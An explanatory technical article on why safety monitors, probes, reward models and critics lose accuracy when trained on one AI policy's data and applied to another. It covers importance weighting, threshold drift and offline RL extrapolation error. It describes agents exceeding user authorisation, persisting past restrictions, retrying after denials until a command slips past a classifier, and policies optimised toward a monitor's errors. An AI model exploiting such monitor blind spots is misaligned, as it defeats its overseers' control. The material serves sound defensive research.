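# Safety monitors trained on a different policy's data

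## What does it mean for a monitor to be trained on another policy's data?

A safety monitor is a model that scores another system's actions or outputs for danger or misbehaviour, so that software or a person can stop the ones that score high. Developers usually build one by collecting examples of behaviour, labelling each as acceptable or not, and training a model to predict the labels. The examples often come from a different system than the one the monitor will later watch.

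The term "policy" comes from reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn to act from rewards. A policy is anything that chooses actions given a situation, written π(a|s), the probability of taking action a in state s (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020, *Offline Reinforcement Learning*). A robot controller is a policy, and so is a language model, whose actions are the responses it writes. The data policy, called the "behaviour policy" in the reinforcement learning literature, is the one whose actions make up the monitor's training data. The guarded policy is the one whose actions the monitor judges in use. Data are on-policy if the guarded policy produced them and off-policy if they came from any other source, such as an older version of the guarded model, a different model or a person.

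Suppose a company runs a coding agent, a language model that edits files and runs commands. The company has a year of logs in which its engineers have marked the harmful commands, such as ones that deleted a branch or copied a password to the wrong server. It trains a classifier on these logs and uses it to check every command before execution. Later, the company replaces the agent with a newer one but keeps the classifier. The classifier still does as well on the old test set, but that test set provides no evidence about how it handles the new agent's longer scripts or the mistakes that the old agent never made.

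Products close to this are in wide use. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands, and blocks a command that goes beyond what the user authorised. OpenAI's *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent with much the same job. Unlike the monitor in the example, both are general language models following written instructions and were not trained on a year of old logs. But Anthropic tuned its classifier to the kinds of misbehaviour it had examples of from internal testing, so the behaviour of earlier models still shaped it.

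### How developers train each kind of scorer

A guard model is a language model trained to classify the text of a conversation as safe or unsafe. It can classify text from any model, but running a second language model is expensive. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues) puts the extra cost at about 25% when Claude 3.5 Haiku filters the traffic of the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

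A probe needs much less compute. It is a small classifier, usually linear, that reads the guarded model's internal activations, the lists of numbers that the model computes for each token (a word or piece of a word) on the way to its output. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe how to train one in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They pass labelled text through the language model, record the activation vector x of every token at one middle layer, and fit a weight vector w so that harmful texts score high and harmless ones low. In the simplest version, a text's score is the average of w·x over all its tokens. The language model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no extra computation.

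Reward models come from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a developer first trains a model to score responses and then trains a policy to raise that score. The reward model's training data are pairs of responses, each labelled with the response a judge preferred. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the usual method takes a language model, adds a small layer that outputs a single number r, and assumes that the judge prefers response A to response B with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ is the S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. Training then maximises the probability of the observed preferences. Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding the same constant to every score does not change these probabilities. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore describes the reward model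 as a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measuring device.

A critic predicts the future. Given a state s and an action a, it estimates the total reward, or total harm, that will follow:

Q^π(s, a) = expected sum of rewards after taking a in s and then following π.

In this definition, the correct value of an action depends on π, the policy that acts next. Opening a production database is harmless if one agent then reads a single row, but dangerous if another agent tends to delete tables that look unused. A critic for the first agent therefore gives the wrong value when the second agent takes the same action.

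### From a score to a flag

To turn a monitor's scores into decisions, somebody picks a threshold and flags or blocks everything that scores above it. Recall is the share of bad cases that the monitor flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of good cases that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. The lie detector in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) caught most lies at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, but it caught more than 99% of them only when it also flagged over 10% of honest responses.

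Where to set the threshold depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Kramár and colleagues chose the value that minimised a weighted average of error rates on a validation set, with a weight of 50 on false alarms in ordinary traffic and 5 on missed attacks. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) instead set the threshold to flag 1% of ordinary chat, and it then caught 95 to 99% of deceptive responses. Both methods fit the threshold to a particular set of data, so a monitor can still rank a new policy's actions in the right order but flag far too many or too few of them.

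Researchers who want a measure that doesn't depend on a threshold report AUROC, the chance that the monitor scores a random bad case above a random good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The probes of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues scored between 0.96 and 0.999. But AUROC averages over every possible false-positive rate, including rates too high for any product. A monitor that caught no bad cases at false-positive rates below 1% and all of them above that would still have an AUROC of 0.99. Cunningham and colleagues therefore use a version that counts only false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, spaced logarithmically.

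Low false-positive rates matter because dangerous commands are rare. If 100 commands in a million are dangerous, a false-positive rate of 1% produces about 10,000 false alarms and at most 100 correct ones.

### Why the data so often come from elsewhere

That rarity is also the main reason for training on another policy's data. Anthropic tested its command classifier on 10,000 real commands from its employees' sessions, but had only 52 real cases of an agent overstepping what its user had allowed. Each case required an agent to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone to capture and label it. The full system wrongly blocked 0.4% of the ordinary commands and missed 17% of the 52 cases. With so few cases, sampling error alone means the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%.

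OpenAI has the same difficulty at a larger scale. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported in March 2026 that the company had monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months. About 1,000 conversations set off moderate alerts, many of them from staff deliberately provoking the system, and no real conversation reached the highest level. Trębacz and colleagues write that internal traffic "undersamples the long tail of possibly dangerous scenarios". They therefore used real traffic to measure how often their reviewer approves legitimate actions, and synthetic cases to measure recall. The reviewer denied 90.3% of the overeager actions in the synthetic cases. This means the two sides of the trade-off were measured on different populations.

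Developers train monitors on several kinds of substitute data. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes on examples with contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive, and on answers to simple role-playing scenarios, then tested them on more realistic deception such as concealed insider trading. Cunningham and colleagues trained probes on about 70,000 prompts, half of them attempts to get help with biological weapons. Claude 3.5 models wrote all the prompts, standing in for human attackers, while the probes read the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet models. In one experiment in *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 wrote whole chains of reasoning, some of which faked compliance. Researchers then recorded the activations of a second model, Qwen3.8-27B, as it processed the text, so its probe learned to detect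 misbehaviour that Qwen had not generated. Using substitute data can reduce accuracy. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) found that a detector fitted to frontier models' text transferred poorly to the trained model's own outputs.

Preference data come from equally varied sources. The rejected response may come from the current policy, an earlier checkpoint, an adversarial generator or a human writer, and *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that this choice determines which distinctions the reward model can learn. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes offline RLHF, which uses a fixed set of preferences collected beforehand, from online RLHF, which can collect new ones during training. Only online RLHF has a chance of keeping the data close to the policy.

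Developers also replace models faster than they rebuild their monitors, and one monitor often serves several models. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Sonnet 5 reviews commands in Claude Code by default, while the agents it reviews may run on various Opus, Haiku and Fable models.

### Four changes that people confuse

When a monitor does worse after a change of model, at least four different things may have happened.

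The guarded policy may take different actions from the policy that produced the training data, even in the same situations. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an example. Earlier models that ran into a restriction stopped and went back to the user, but a new model, trained to work for long periods, often kept trying. OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured this behaviour, and the company paused access to the model. Those evaluations tested the model rather than a monitor, so they don't measure how much accuracy a monitor would lose. But logs from the earlier models would have contained few examples of this persistence for a monitor to learn from. This is covariate shift, in which the mix of actions changes but the correct label for any given action stays the same. Its effect on the monitor's accuracy depends largely on coverage, the extent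 to which the training data contain the actions that the guarded policy takes.

The topic or task can also change while the policy stays the same. Kramár and colleagues trained probes for one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on short prompts and then tested them on attacks within prompts of up to about a million tokens. A simple averaging probe missed 13.69% of short attacks and 99.13% of long ones, presumably because averaging over so many harmless tokens dilutes the few harmful ones. Another probe, which adds up the highest token scores from 20 learned detectors, missed none of the long attacks, but its false-positive rate on ordinary traffic rose from 1.12% for short prompts to 82.14% for long ones. Because the policy did not change, these failures are not evidence about how monitors perform on new policies.

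The correct label for an input may also change. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) notes that sending code to a repository can be routine or a leak, depending on where the code goes. If the monitor sees only the text of the command, the same input needs different labels in different companies, and more examples of the same kind won't resolve the ambiguity. Anthropic wrote explicit rules about which information may go where, and gave the classifier information about whether the destination is public, private or trusted. For a critic, a new policy can by itself change the correct label, because the value of an action depends on what the policy does afterwards.

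Finally, the model's internal activations may change even when the text does not, which affects only probes. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, isolated this effect by training probes on two language models, freezing the probes, and testing them again after the models were updated. The test prompts and labels stayed the same, so any drop in the probes' performance had to come from the activations. Guard models such as Llama Guard, WildGuard and ShieldGemma avoid this problem because they take text as input, although a new policy can still write text unlike anything in their training data.

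Replacing a model may well bring several of these changes at once. Finding out which ones is worthwhile because fresh labels for the new policy's actions are expensive and will do little to help a monitor that lacks information about where a file is going.

### A policy trained to raise the score

A guarded policy that merely differs from the one the monitor was trained on sometimes takes actions that the monitor misjudges, but only by accident. The problem is worse when training rewards the policy for a good score from the monitor. If the monitor rates some kind of response too highly, training makes that response more common, and the policy moves towards the monitor's errors. In reinforcement learning, Levine and colleagues likewise attribute part of the distribution shift to the new policy visiting different states, and a subtler part to the act of maximising.

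A reward model is in this position by design. The well-known result is overoptimisation, where the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. A monitor that only blocks commands during deployment is not in this position, as long as nobody uses its verdicts for training.

Repeated attempts can select for a monitor's mistakes even without training. When Anthropic's classifier blocks a command, the agent receives the reason and may try something else, until three denials in a row or twenty in total stop the session. If an agent made three dangerous attempts, each with an independent 17% chance of getting past the classifier, the chance that at least one got through would be about 43%. That overstates the real risk, since successive attempts resemble each other and the agent is instructed to look for a safer path. In OpenAI's similar system, the agent finds an acceptable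 path after more than half of denials.

Developers need to know how much accuracy a monitor loses when the policy changes, whether they can estimate that loss from old data before deployment, and how to repair it. The most obvious repair is to add examples from the new policy to those from the old one. However, much of the evidence for doing so shows only that an agent trained on the mixture performs better. Developers also need evidence that a monitor trained on the mixture catches more of the new policy's misbehaviour.

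## Why can a monitor that is accurate on one policy be wrong about another?

A monitor's error rate is an average over actions, weighted by how often the policy takes each one. If the monitor is wrong mostly about actions the old policy seldom took, its error rate on the old test set will be low, however serious those mistakes are. When a new policy takes those actions more often, the error rate rises, even if the monitor hasn't changed.

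To make this precise, let p be the data policy, q the guarded policy and e(a) the monitor's error rate on action a. ("Action" here includes the situation in which the policy acts.) The monitor's average error on the guarded policy is

E_q[e] = Σ q(a) · e(a),

where the sum runs over all actions. Multiplying and dividing each term by p(a) turns this into an average over the old policy's actions:

E_q[e] = Σ p(a) · (q(a)/p(a)) · e(a) = E_p[(q/p) · e].

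The ratio q(a)/p(a) is the importance weight of action a. An action that the new policy takes ten times as often as the old one counts ten times as much.

The equation is exact if two conditions hold. The old policy must give some probability to every action the new one takes, since otherwise the ratio divides by zero. And e(a) must be the same whichever policy took the action. The second condition holds under covariate shift for a monitor that reads text, but it can fail for a probe or a critic.

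### An example with three actions

Suppose an old coding agent and a new one can each only read files, edit them or change who has access to them. The monitor judges 99% of reads and edits correctly but is always wrong about access changes. The old agent almost never changed access, but the new one often does, so the monitor is less accurate on the new agent.

| Action | Probability under p | Probability under q | Weight q/p | Monitor's error rate |
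|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.900 | 0.5 | 0.56 | 1% |
| B | 0.099 | 0.2 | 2.02 | 1% |
| C | 0.001 | 0.3 | 300 | 100% |

The average error on the old agent is 0.900 × 0.01 + 0.099 × 0.01 + 0.001 × 1 = 0.011, or 1.1%. On the new agent it is 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.307, or 30.7%.

A test on old data can miss the problem. If a developer draws 1,000 actions at random from the old agent's logs, there is a 37% chance that none of them is a C. The monitor then seems to have an error rate of about 1%.

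### What the old error rate can guarantee

Developers rarely know the error rate on every kind of action, so a guarantee that needed only averages over old data would be useful. The simplest one replaces every weight with the largest:

E_q[e] ≤ max(q/p) · E_p[e].

In the example, the largest weight is 300, so the bound is 300 × 1.1%, or about 330%. This is useless because no error rate can exceed 100%. With a weight of 300, the bound is informative only if the old error rate is below a third of a percent.

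A second bound uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the two mean squares:

E_q[e] ≤ √( E_p[(q/p)²] · E_p[e²] ).

The mean squared weight is 0.900 × 0.56² + 0.099 × 2.02² + 0.001 × 300², or about 90.7. The mean squared error is 0.900 × 0.01² + 0.099 × 0.01² + 0.001 × 1², or about 0.0011. The bound is the square root of their product, 31.6%, which is just above the true value of 30.7%.

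The bound is this close to the true error because the weights and the errors are both largest for the same action. If the monitor were wrong about C only 1% of the time, its true error on the new agent would be 1%, but the bound would still be 9.5%. Computing the 31.6% bound also requires a separate error rate for each kind of action. If a developer can only mark each verdict as right (0) or wrong (1), squaring leaves these values unchanged, so the mean squared error equals the ordinary error rate of 1.1% and the bound rises to 99.8%.

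Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, apply the same inequality to a reward model that scores a later policy. They call the square root of the mean squared weight the coverage coefficient. It equals 1 when the two policies are identical and about 9.5 in the three-action example. They show that the reward model's average error on the new policy is at most this coefficient times its root-mean-square error on the training data. This bound is hard to compute because, as they point out, preference labels do not usually reveal the reward model's squared error against the true reward. It still shows which two quantities matter, and both also appear in the guarantee that *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) gives for a simpler procedure, in which software draws N responses from a language model and keeps the one the reward model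 scores highest.

Tang and colleagues also split the coefficient into one factor for the change in prompts and another for the change in policy. The overall coefficient is at most the product of the two, so if a developer changes the model and its users at the same time, two moderate shifts can produce a large bound.

For a language model, importance weights can become very large even when the two policies look similar. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its weight is the product of the ratios between the two policies' probabilities for each token. If the new policy is 5% more likely than the old one to choose each token of a 200-token response, the weight of that response is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000. Levine and colleagues explain that, as a result, the variance of estimators built on importance weights can grow without limit as the sequence gets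 longer.

### Does more data from the old policy help?

These calculations take the monitor as given, but a developer might hope that training it on enough old data would teach it to judge every action, including action C, correctly. *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) shows that whether this hope is justified depends on whether the model is correctly specified, meaning that some setting of its parameters reproduces the true relation between inputs and labels. If it is, ordinary training on the old data, without weights, is the best choice as the amount of data grows without limit.

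*Lecture 3* (Tian, 2024) gives a short argument for this. For any single input x, the true label probabilities have the lowest expected log loss (the usual penalty for giving the observed label a low probability). Any other prediction has a higher expected loss, by the KL divergence between the true probabilities and the predicted ones, which is never negative. The true parameters are therefore best for each input separately, and so for any mixture of inputs. Training on p and training on q lead to the same parameters, and covariate shift does no lasting harm, as long as the data from p cover enough inputs to determine those parameters.

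Getting there may still take a great deal of data. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, proved that, once there is enough data, the excess loss on the new distribution is at most proportional, up to a logarithmic factor, to

Tr(I_q · I_p⁻¹) / n,

where n is the number of labelled old examples and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The matrices I_p and I_q are the Fisher information of the old and new data, which measures how precisely data of each kind determine the parameters. They also proved that no other algorithm can do better by more than a constant factor.

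If the monitor in the three-action example learned a separate parameter for each action, the trace would be the sum of the three importance weights, about 303, compared with 3 if the policy had not changed. The developer would therefore need roughly 100 times as many labelled examples to reach the same loss on the new agent.

No setting of a misspecified model's parameters is right everywhere, so the best setting depends on the data. Suppose very short and very long scripts are harmful and medium-length ones are harmless, but the monitor can only learn rules of the form "flag every script above a certain length". The old agent's scripts are 5% short, 75% medium and 20% long, so the best available rule flags only the long ones and is wrong 5% of the time. The new agent's scripts are 60% short, 10% medium and 30% long. On these, the old rule is wrong 60% of the time, while a rule that flags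 everything would be wrong only 10% of the time. The old data include all three kinds of script, but training on more of the same data would still produce the old rule.

Importance weights help here. If each short script counts 12 times as much in training and each medium one only 0.13 times as much, flagging everything becomes the best rule on the old data. Shimodaira also showed that, for a misspecified model with unlimited data, q/p is the best weight. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021), which is about medical data, makes the general point that an over-constrained model may fit well only in some regions of its input space. Training on q/p-weighted data moves the good fit to the regions that the new policy visits. A monitor that could learn two cut-offs instead of one would make no mistakes on either agent and would need no weights.

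Researchers differ on which of these cases describes modern models. Ge and colleagues argue that large models are expressive enough to be approximately well specified. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) assume instead that a reward model generally cannot represent human preferences exactly, so the best reward model for the policy at the start of training is not the best one later, even with unlimited preference data.

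The two views make different predictions. If a monitor is well specified, its error on the new policy should keep falling as the developer adds data from the old policy, whereas if it is misspecified, the error should level off above what training on the new policy's data would achieve. A linear probe seems more likely to be misspecified than a large guard model, since it can only separate harmful from harmless activations with a flat boundary. But *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) warns that flexible models can be misspecified too.

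Even for a misspecified monitor, weighted training may not achieve much. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021) proves that if a classifier can separate its training examples perfectly, the weights have a negligible effect on the classifier that long training produces. Large networks can often separate their training examples this way. Weights also make training noisier. According to *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019), a weighted classifier converges only if the mean squared weight is finite, and a few heavily weighted examples can dominate the result. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) finds that the best strength of correction depends on things the developer doesn't know, including how severe the shift is and how badly the model is misspecified. Ackermann and colleagues nevertheless retrain reward models with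 such weights.

A correctly specified monitor may not need its training examples weighted, but its average error on the old policy's data is still the wrong estimate of its error on the new policy. *Nonparametric Goodness-of-fit Testing under Covariate Shift* (2026) makes this distinction between training and measuring error, and describes weighting as generally necessary for an unbiased estimate of error on the new distribution.

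### Actions that the old data do not contain

Now suppose that the old agent never changed access permissions, so p(C) = 0 and B makes up the missing 0.1%. The weighted average over old data then includes only A and B and comes to 0.7%, whether the monitor is always right about C or always wrong. The true error on the new agent could be anything from 0.7% to 30.7%, and no amount of old data would narrow the range. Weighting can make rare examples count for more, but the old data contains no examples of C to weight.

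This failure is separate from misspecification. In the script example, the old data included every kind of script, but the monitor was too simple to use them all. Here, however flexible the monitor is, the old data fit both a version that is right about C and a version that is wrong about it. Labelling more of the old actions doesn't help either. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) studies how best to choose which logged examples to label, and notes that no labelling strategy can make up for a direction that the best policy uses but the logs don't cover.

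Language models technically meet the coverage condition because softmax, the function that turns their outputs into probabilities, never gives a token a probability of exactly zero. As Ackermann and colleagues observe, every possible response therefore has some probability under every such model, and the importance weight always exists. But a very rare response can still be missing from the logs. If the old agent would run a certain kind of command once in a trillion actions, a year of logs will almost certainly not include one, and the monitor will have no more examples to train on than if p(C) were zero. The error bound that Ackermann and colleagues give for weighted training grows in proportion to the largest weight, which would be extremely large in such a case.

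A monitor can still be right about an action it has never seen. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* defines coverage by the features of the examples, so the data need not include every action. A monitor might have learned from separate examples that deleting files raises the risk and that working on a backup server raises it too. If the two effects add up, it can correctly judge a deletion on a backup server without having seen one. The result of Ge and colleagues can hold without any limit on q/p because a correctly specified model can extrapolate, as long as the old data determine all its parameters. But if the old agent never deleted anything on a backup server, the developer cannot tell from its logs whether the two effects add up, and has to assume they do or get examples from elsewhere.

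### How errors compound over a sequence of actions

Each action an agent takes in a session affects the situations that follow. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, analysed the effect of this on a policy that learns by copying an expert. The policy may be accurate in the situations the expert visits, but one mistake can take it into a situation the expert never encountered.

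Suppose a session has T steps, and the copy makes a mistake with probability ε at each step on the expert's path. A mistake can take it off the path, so its chance of leaving is about ε per step. Its training data don't show the right action off the path, so in the worst case it is wrong at every remaining step, which adds at most T mistakes. The expected number of mistakes is therefore at most T × ε × T, or T²ε.

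With ε at 1% and 20 steps, a policy whose mistakes didn't affect later steps would make 0.2 mistakes on average, while a policy that made a mistake at every step after its first one would make about 2.0. Doubling the session to 40 steps doubles the first number to 0.4 and nearly quadruples the second to 7.2.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) points to problems in which the extra cost does grow with the square of the horizon, T. It also shows that the cost grows only in proportion to T when the expert can easily recover from the copy's mistakes. If ε is the copy's error rate in the situations it actually visits, and a single mistake adds at most u to the total cost when the expert takes over straight afterwards, the total extra cost is at most uTε. When recovery is easy, u is small. This reasoning underlies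 DAgger, the paper's method of training on situations that the learner itself has reached.

Later work shows that the total loss does not always grow with the square of the horizon. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can avoid quadratic growth, even one that may query the expert while acting. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that the total loss grows at most linearly if the expert is deterministic, the learner uses the same parameters at every step, its model class contains the expert's policy, and training minimises log loss. If the range of the total reward is also fixed, the total loss need not grow at all. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the learned policies did no worse on longer tasks. But *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning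 when Actions are Continuous* (2025) constructs problems with continuous actions, such as motor commands, in which errors grow exponentially with the horizon.

All these results are about policies and do not carry over directly to a monitor that only watches. Its verdict on one action does not affect the next action, so its mistakes cannot lead it into unfamiliar situations. In a session of T actions, its expected number of mistakes is T times its average error rate on the guarded policy's actions.

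That average error rate can itself rise with T, however, because the guarded policy may move further from the old logs as a session goes on. Suppose that at each step there is a chance of at most δ that it does something the data policy would not have done in the same situation. By step t the chance that the session has diverged is at most tδ. Let the monitor have an error rate of ε on the old policy's sessions and, in the worst case, be wrong about everything after a divergence. Its expected number of mistakes is then at most

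Tε + δ · T(T + 1)/2.

The square of the horizon appears again, but it now multiplies δ, the difference between the two policies, instead of the monitor's error rate. Over 20 steps, with ε and δ both at 1%, the first term is 0.2 and the second is 2.1. Improving the monitor on the old logs would reduce only the first term. The second term is a worst case, and a monitor that generalises well would stay far below it.

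A monitor that blocks actions affects which actions it evaluates next, because agents try again after a denial. Logs from an agent that nobody blocked contain no such second attempts. Mistakes could therefore compound, for instance if a wrongful denial pushes the agent towards an unusual workaround that the monitor also misclassifies. How fast they would compound depends on how agents react to denials, which the theorems about imitation do not cover.

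### When the ranking survives but the threshold fails

Suppose a monitor gives the old agent's harmless commands scores spread evenly between 0 and 50, and its harmful ones scores between 60 and 90. A threshold of 55 separates them. The new agent writes longer commands, and longer commands tend to score higher, so its harmless commands are spread evenly between 20 and 70 and its harmful ones score between 80 and 110. Every harmful command still scores above every harmless one, so the AUROC is 1 for both agents. But the old threshold now flags 30% of the new agent's harmless commands.

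If the new agent's commands instead scored 20 points lower than the old agent's, the same threshold would miss half of the harmful ones. This shift is more dangerous than an upward one because no false alarms would reveal it.

A new threshold completely fixes both cases, but it won't fix every failure. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), which studies how vehicles detect objects with laser sensors, distinguishes several reasons why a threshold that works in one condition may fail in another. The scores of good and bad cases may both shift, as in the example. They may overlap more, and then no threshold does as well as before. Or bad cases may become more common. If 100 in a million commands are dangerous, a monitor with a recall of 90% misses 10 of them. If 10,000 are dangerous, it misses 1,000, even though its recall, false-positive rate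 and AUROC are unchanged.

AUROC detects only the increased overlap. To catch the other problems, an evaluation has to keep the threshold fixed. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) does this for detectors of jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's safety training). It sets the threshold to allow a chosen false-positive rate on one collection of harmless prompts, then compares that rate with the one on a different collection.

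Thresholds sometimes transfer. In tests of a safety layer for medical summaries, *CARE* (2026) took thresholds set on one dataset to limit omissions and applied them to another. Omissions stayed within the 15% limit in 19 of 20 transfers and reached 15.5% in the other. The thresholds had kept omissions well below the limit on their original data, and this margin offset most of the effect of changing datasets. But the transferred thresholds were not efficient and the formal guarantee no longer applied, so *CARE* recommends setting new thresholds when the data change.

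## Why do critics trained on logged data overrate actions they have never seen?

The monitors discussed so far learn from labels that a person or another model has attached to recorded actions, but a critic usually has no such labels. Adding up the rewards that followed each action in the log would give that action's value under the data policy, but a developer who wants to improve on that policy needs the value under a different one. The critic therefore builds its training targets partly from its own predictions, including some for actions missing from the log. Errors in those predictions then spread to its values for actions it has seen.

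### How the error enters and spreads

Q-learning, the classic way to train a critic, works on recorded transitions (s, a, r, s′): a state, the action taken there, the reward received and the state that followed. For each transition, training moves the critic's value Q(s, a) towards the Bellman target

y = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), with the maximum taken over all actions a′.

The discount factor γ, just below 1, makes later rewards count slightly less. The log contains s, a, r and s′, but not a′. The maximum is taken over every action possible in s′, including those the data policy never took there. The network outputs values for these actions too, although no training example has corrected them. When actions are continuous, such as motor torques, a program can't check them all, so a second network called the actor learns to output the action with the highest Q, which may also be one the data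 policy never took.

Suppose three actions are available in s′, each truly worth 10. The log contains one of them, and the critic values it correctly. For each of the other two, the critic's estimate is independently 14 or 6 with equal probability, so it is right on average. The maximum of the three estimates is 14 unless both unseen actions are valued at 6, which happens a quarter of the time. Its average is 0.75 × 14 + 0.25 × 10 = 13, which is 3 more than any action is worth. With five unseen actions instead of two, the average rises to 13.9.

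The policy that follows this critic may also choose badly. If the unseen actions were truly worth 7, the critic would value each at either 11 or 3. The policy would then choose an unseen action over the familiar one three times out of four, and lose 3 each time.

The Bellman target passes the overestimate back to earlier states, a process called bootstrapping. With γ = 0.99, an excess of 3 in s′ adds 2.97 to the value of the action that led there. If the state before adds another excess of 3, the amount passed back becomes 0.99 × (2.97 + 3), or about 5.9. After ten such steps it is about 28, and in an endless task it approaches 297. The error can grow larger in a real network, because raising the value of a logged action may also raise the values of similar unseen actions, which raises the next target.

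An agent that can still act in the world corrects such mistakes by trying the overrated action and learning from the disappointing reward. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) points out that the optimism can even help such an agent by leading it to explore. With a fixed log, the agent can't try the action, so nothing corrects the error.

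### The experiments that established this

Fujimoto and colleagues named the problem extrapolation error and demonstrated it on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. In one experiment, they trained two DDPG agents side by side on the same data for a million steps. The only difference was that one agent chose the actions while the other just learned from the recordings. The second agent did much worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged.

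Broader or better data did not solve the problem. The researchers collected another million steps, adding a lot of random noise so that the log would cover many actions, but the critic trained on it was still highly unstable. They also tried a million steps from a trained expert. The critic overrated actions that the expert would not have taken, so the learner soon switched to them and failed to learn the task. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) reported similar failures on several Atari games. Existing algorithms trained on one policy's data did worse than both that policy and a standard agent that could play the games while learning.

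*Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (Kumar, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) provides strong evidence that the cause is missing actions and not simply a shortage of data, as in ordinary overfitting. With expert data from HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the learned policy's actual returns were negative, while the critic's predictions were so large that the paper plots their logarithms. Adding more data did not close the gap. But a standard algorithm often did well on data from a completely random policy, which leaves out no kind of action and so gives the critic fewer unfamiliar actions to misjudge. This is a problem for safety because dangerous actions are among those most likely to be missing from a careful system's logs.

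### Keeping the policy close to the log

The obvious remedy is to keep the critic and the policy from using unfamiliar actions. Fujimoto and colleagues' BCQ algorithm does this by training a generative model to imitate the logged actions. In each state, it samples several candidates from that model, adjusts them slightly, and picks the one with the highest Q-value. They proved that in a deterministic environment, the exact value of a policy can be computed from a log that contains every transition the policy makes. In their experiments, BCQ matched or beat the policy that generated the data in every task, including one where that policy acted at random 30% of the time.

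When the data policy acts almost at random, a learner that stays close to it does too, even if the log contains everything needed to do better. Kumar and colleagues therefore proposed BEAR, which allows even rare actions, as long as the data policy takes them with more than negligible probability. Their error bound has one term that grows as the set of allowed policies moves away from the data, and another that grows as the set becomes too small to contain a good policy. When trained on a million steps from a half-trained policy, BEAR clearly outperformed BCQ, whose scores were often close to those of plain imitation. BEAR's performance still sometimes deteriorated in long training runs.

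Implicit Q-learning, a later method that much of the safety work below borrows from, never asks the critic about an unseen action. It replaces the maximum in the Bellman target with a separately learned state value V(s′), which it fits only to the Q-values of logged actions, using the loss

|ω − 1(u < 0)| · u², where u = Q(s, a) − V(s).

The indicator 1(u < 0) equals 1 when u is negative and 0 otherwise. With ω = 0.5, the loss weights errors in both directions equally and V is an ordinary average. With ω = 0.9, the loss weights errors nine times as heavily when V is too low as when it is too high, so V moves towards the value of the best logged actions. If a log contains two equally common actions worth 4 and 10, V is 7 with ω = 0.5 and 9.4 with ω = 0.9. Statisticians call this value an expectile. As ω approaches 1, V approaches the value of the best action in the log, but the method can't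 exploit a better action outside the log.

### Penalising unfamiliar actions

Conservative Q-learning, or CQL, lets the critic score every action but lowers the scores of those that the policy favours and the log does not. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained the critic to minimise

α · ( E_π[Q(s, a)] − E_β[Q(s, a)] ) + ½ · E_β[ (Q(s, a) − y)² ].

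Here β is the policy that generated the logged data, π is the policy under evaluation, y is a Bellman target computed with π's next actions, and α sets the penalty's strength. All states come from the log.

For a critic that stores a separate value for each action in a single state, the minimum has a simple form:

Q(a) = y(a) − α · (w(a) − 1),

where w(a) = π(a)/β(a) is the importance weight. The three-action coding agent from the previous section shows the effect. With α = 0.1, the value of action C (changing access), whose weight is 300, falls by 29.9. Action B falls by 0.1. Action A, which the new agent takes less often than the old one, rises by 0.04. Averaged over the new agent's actions, values fall by about 9.

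This explains why CQL's guarantee applies to an average. Kumar and colleagues proved that, with high probability, a large enough α keeps the policy's predicted value in every logged state at or below its true value. The critic may still overrate a particular action, as it does with A here. If the developer removes the second term, E_β[Q], the guarantee holds for each action separately, but the critic's estimates become much more pessimistic.

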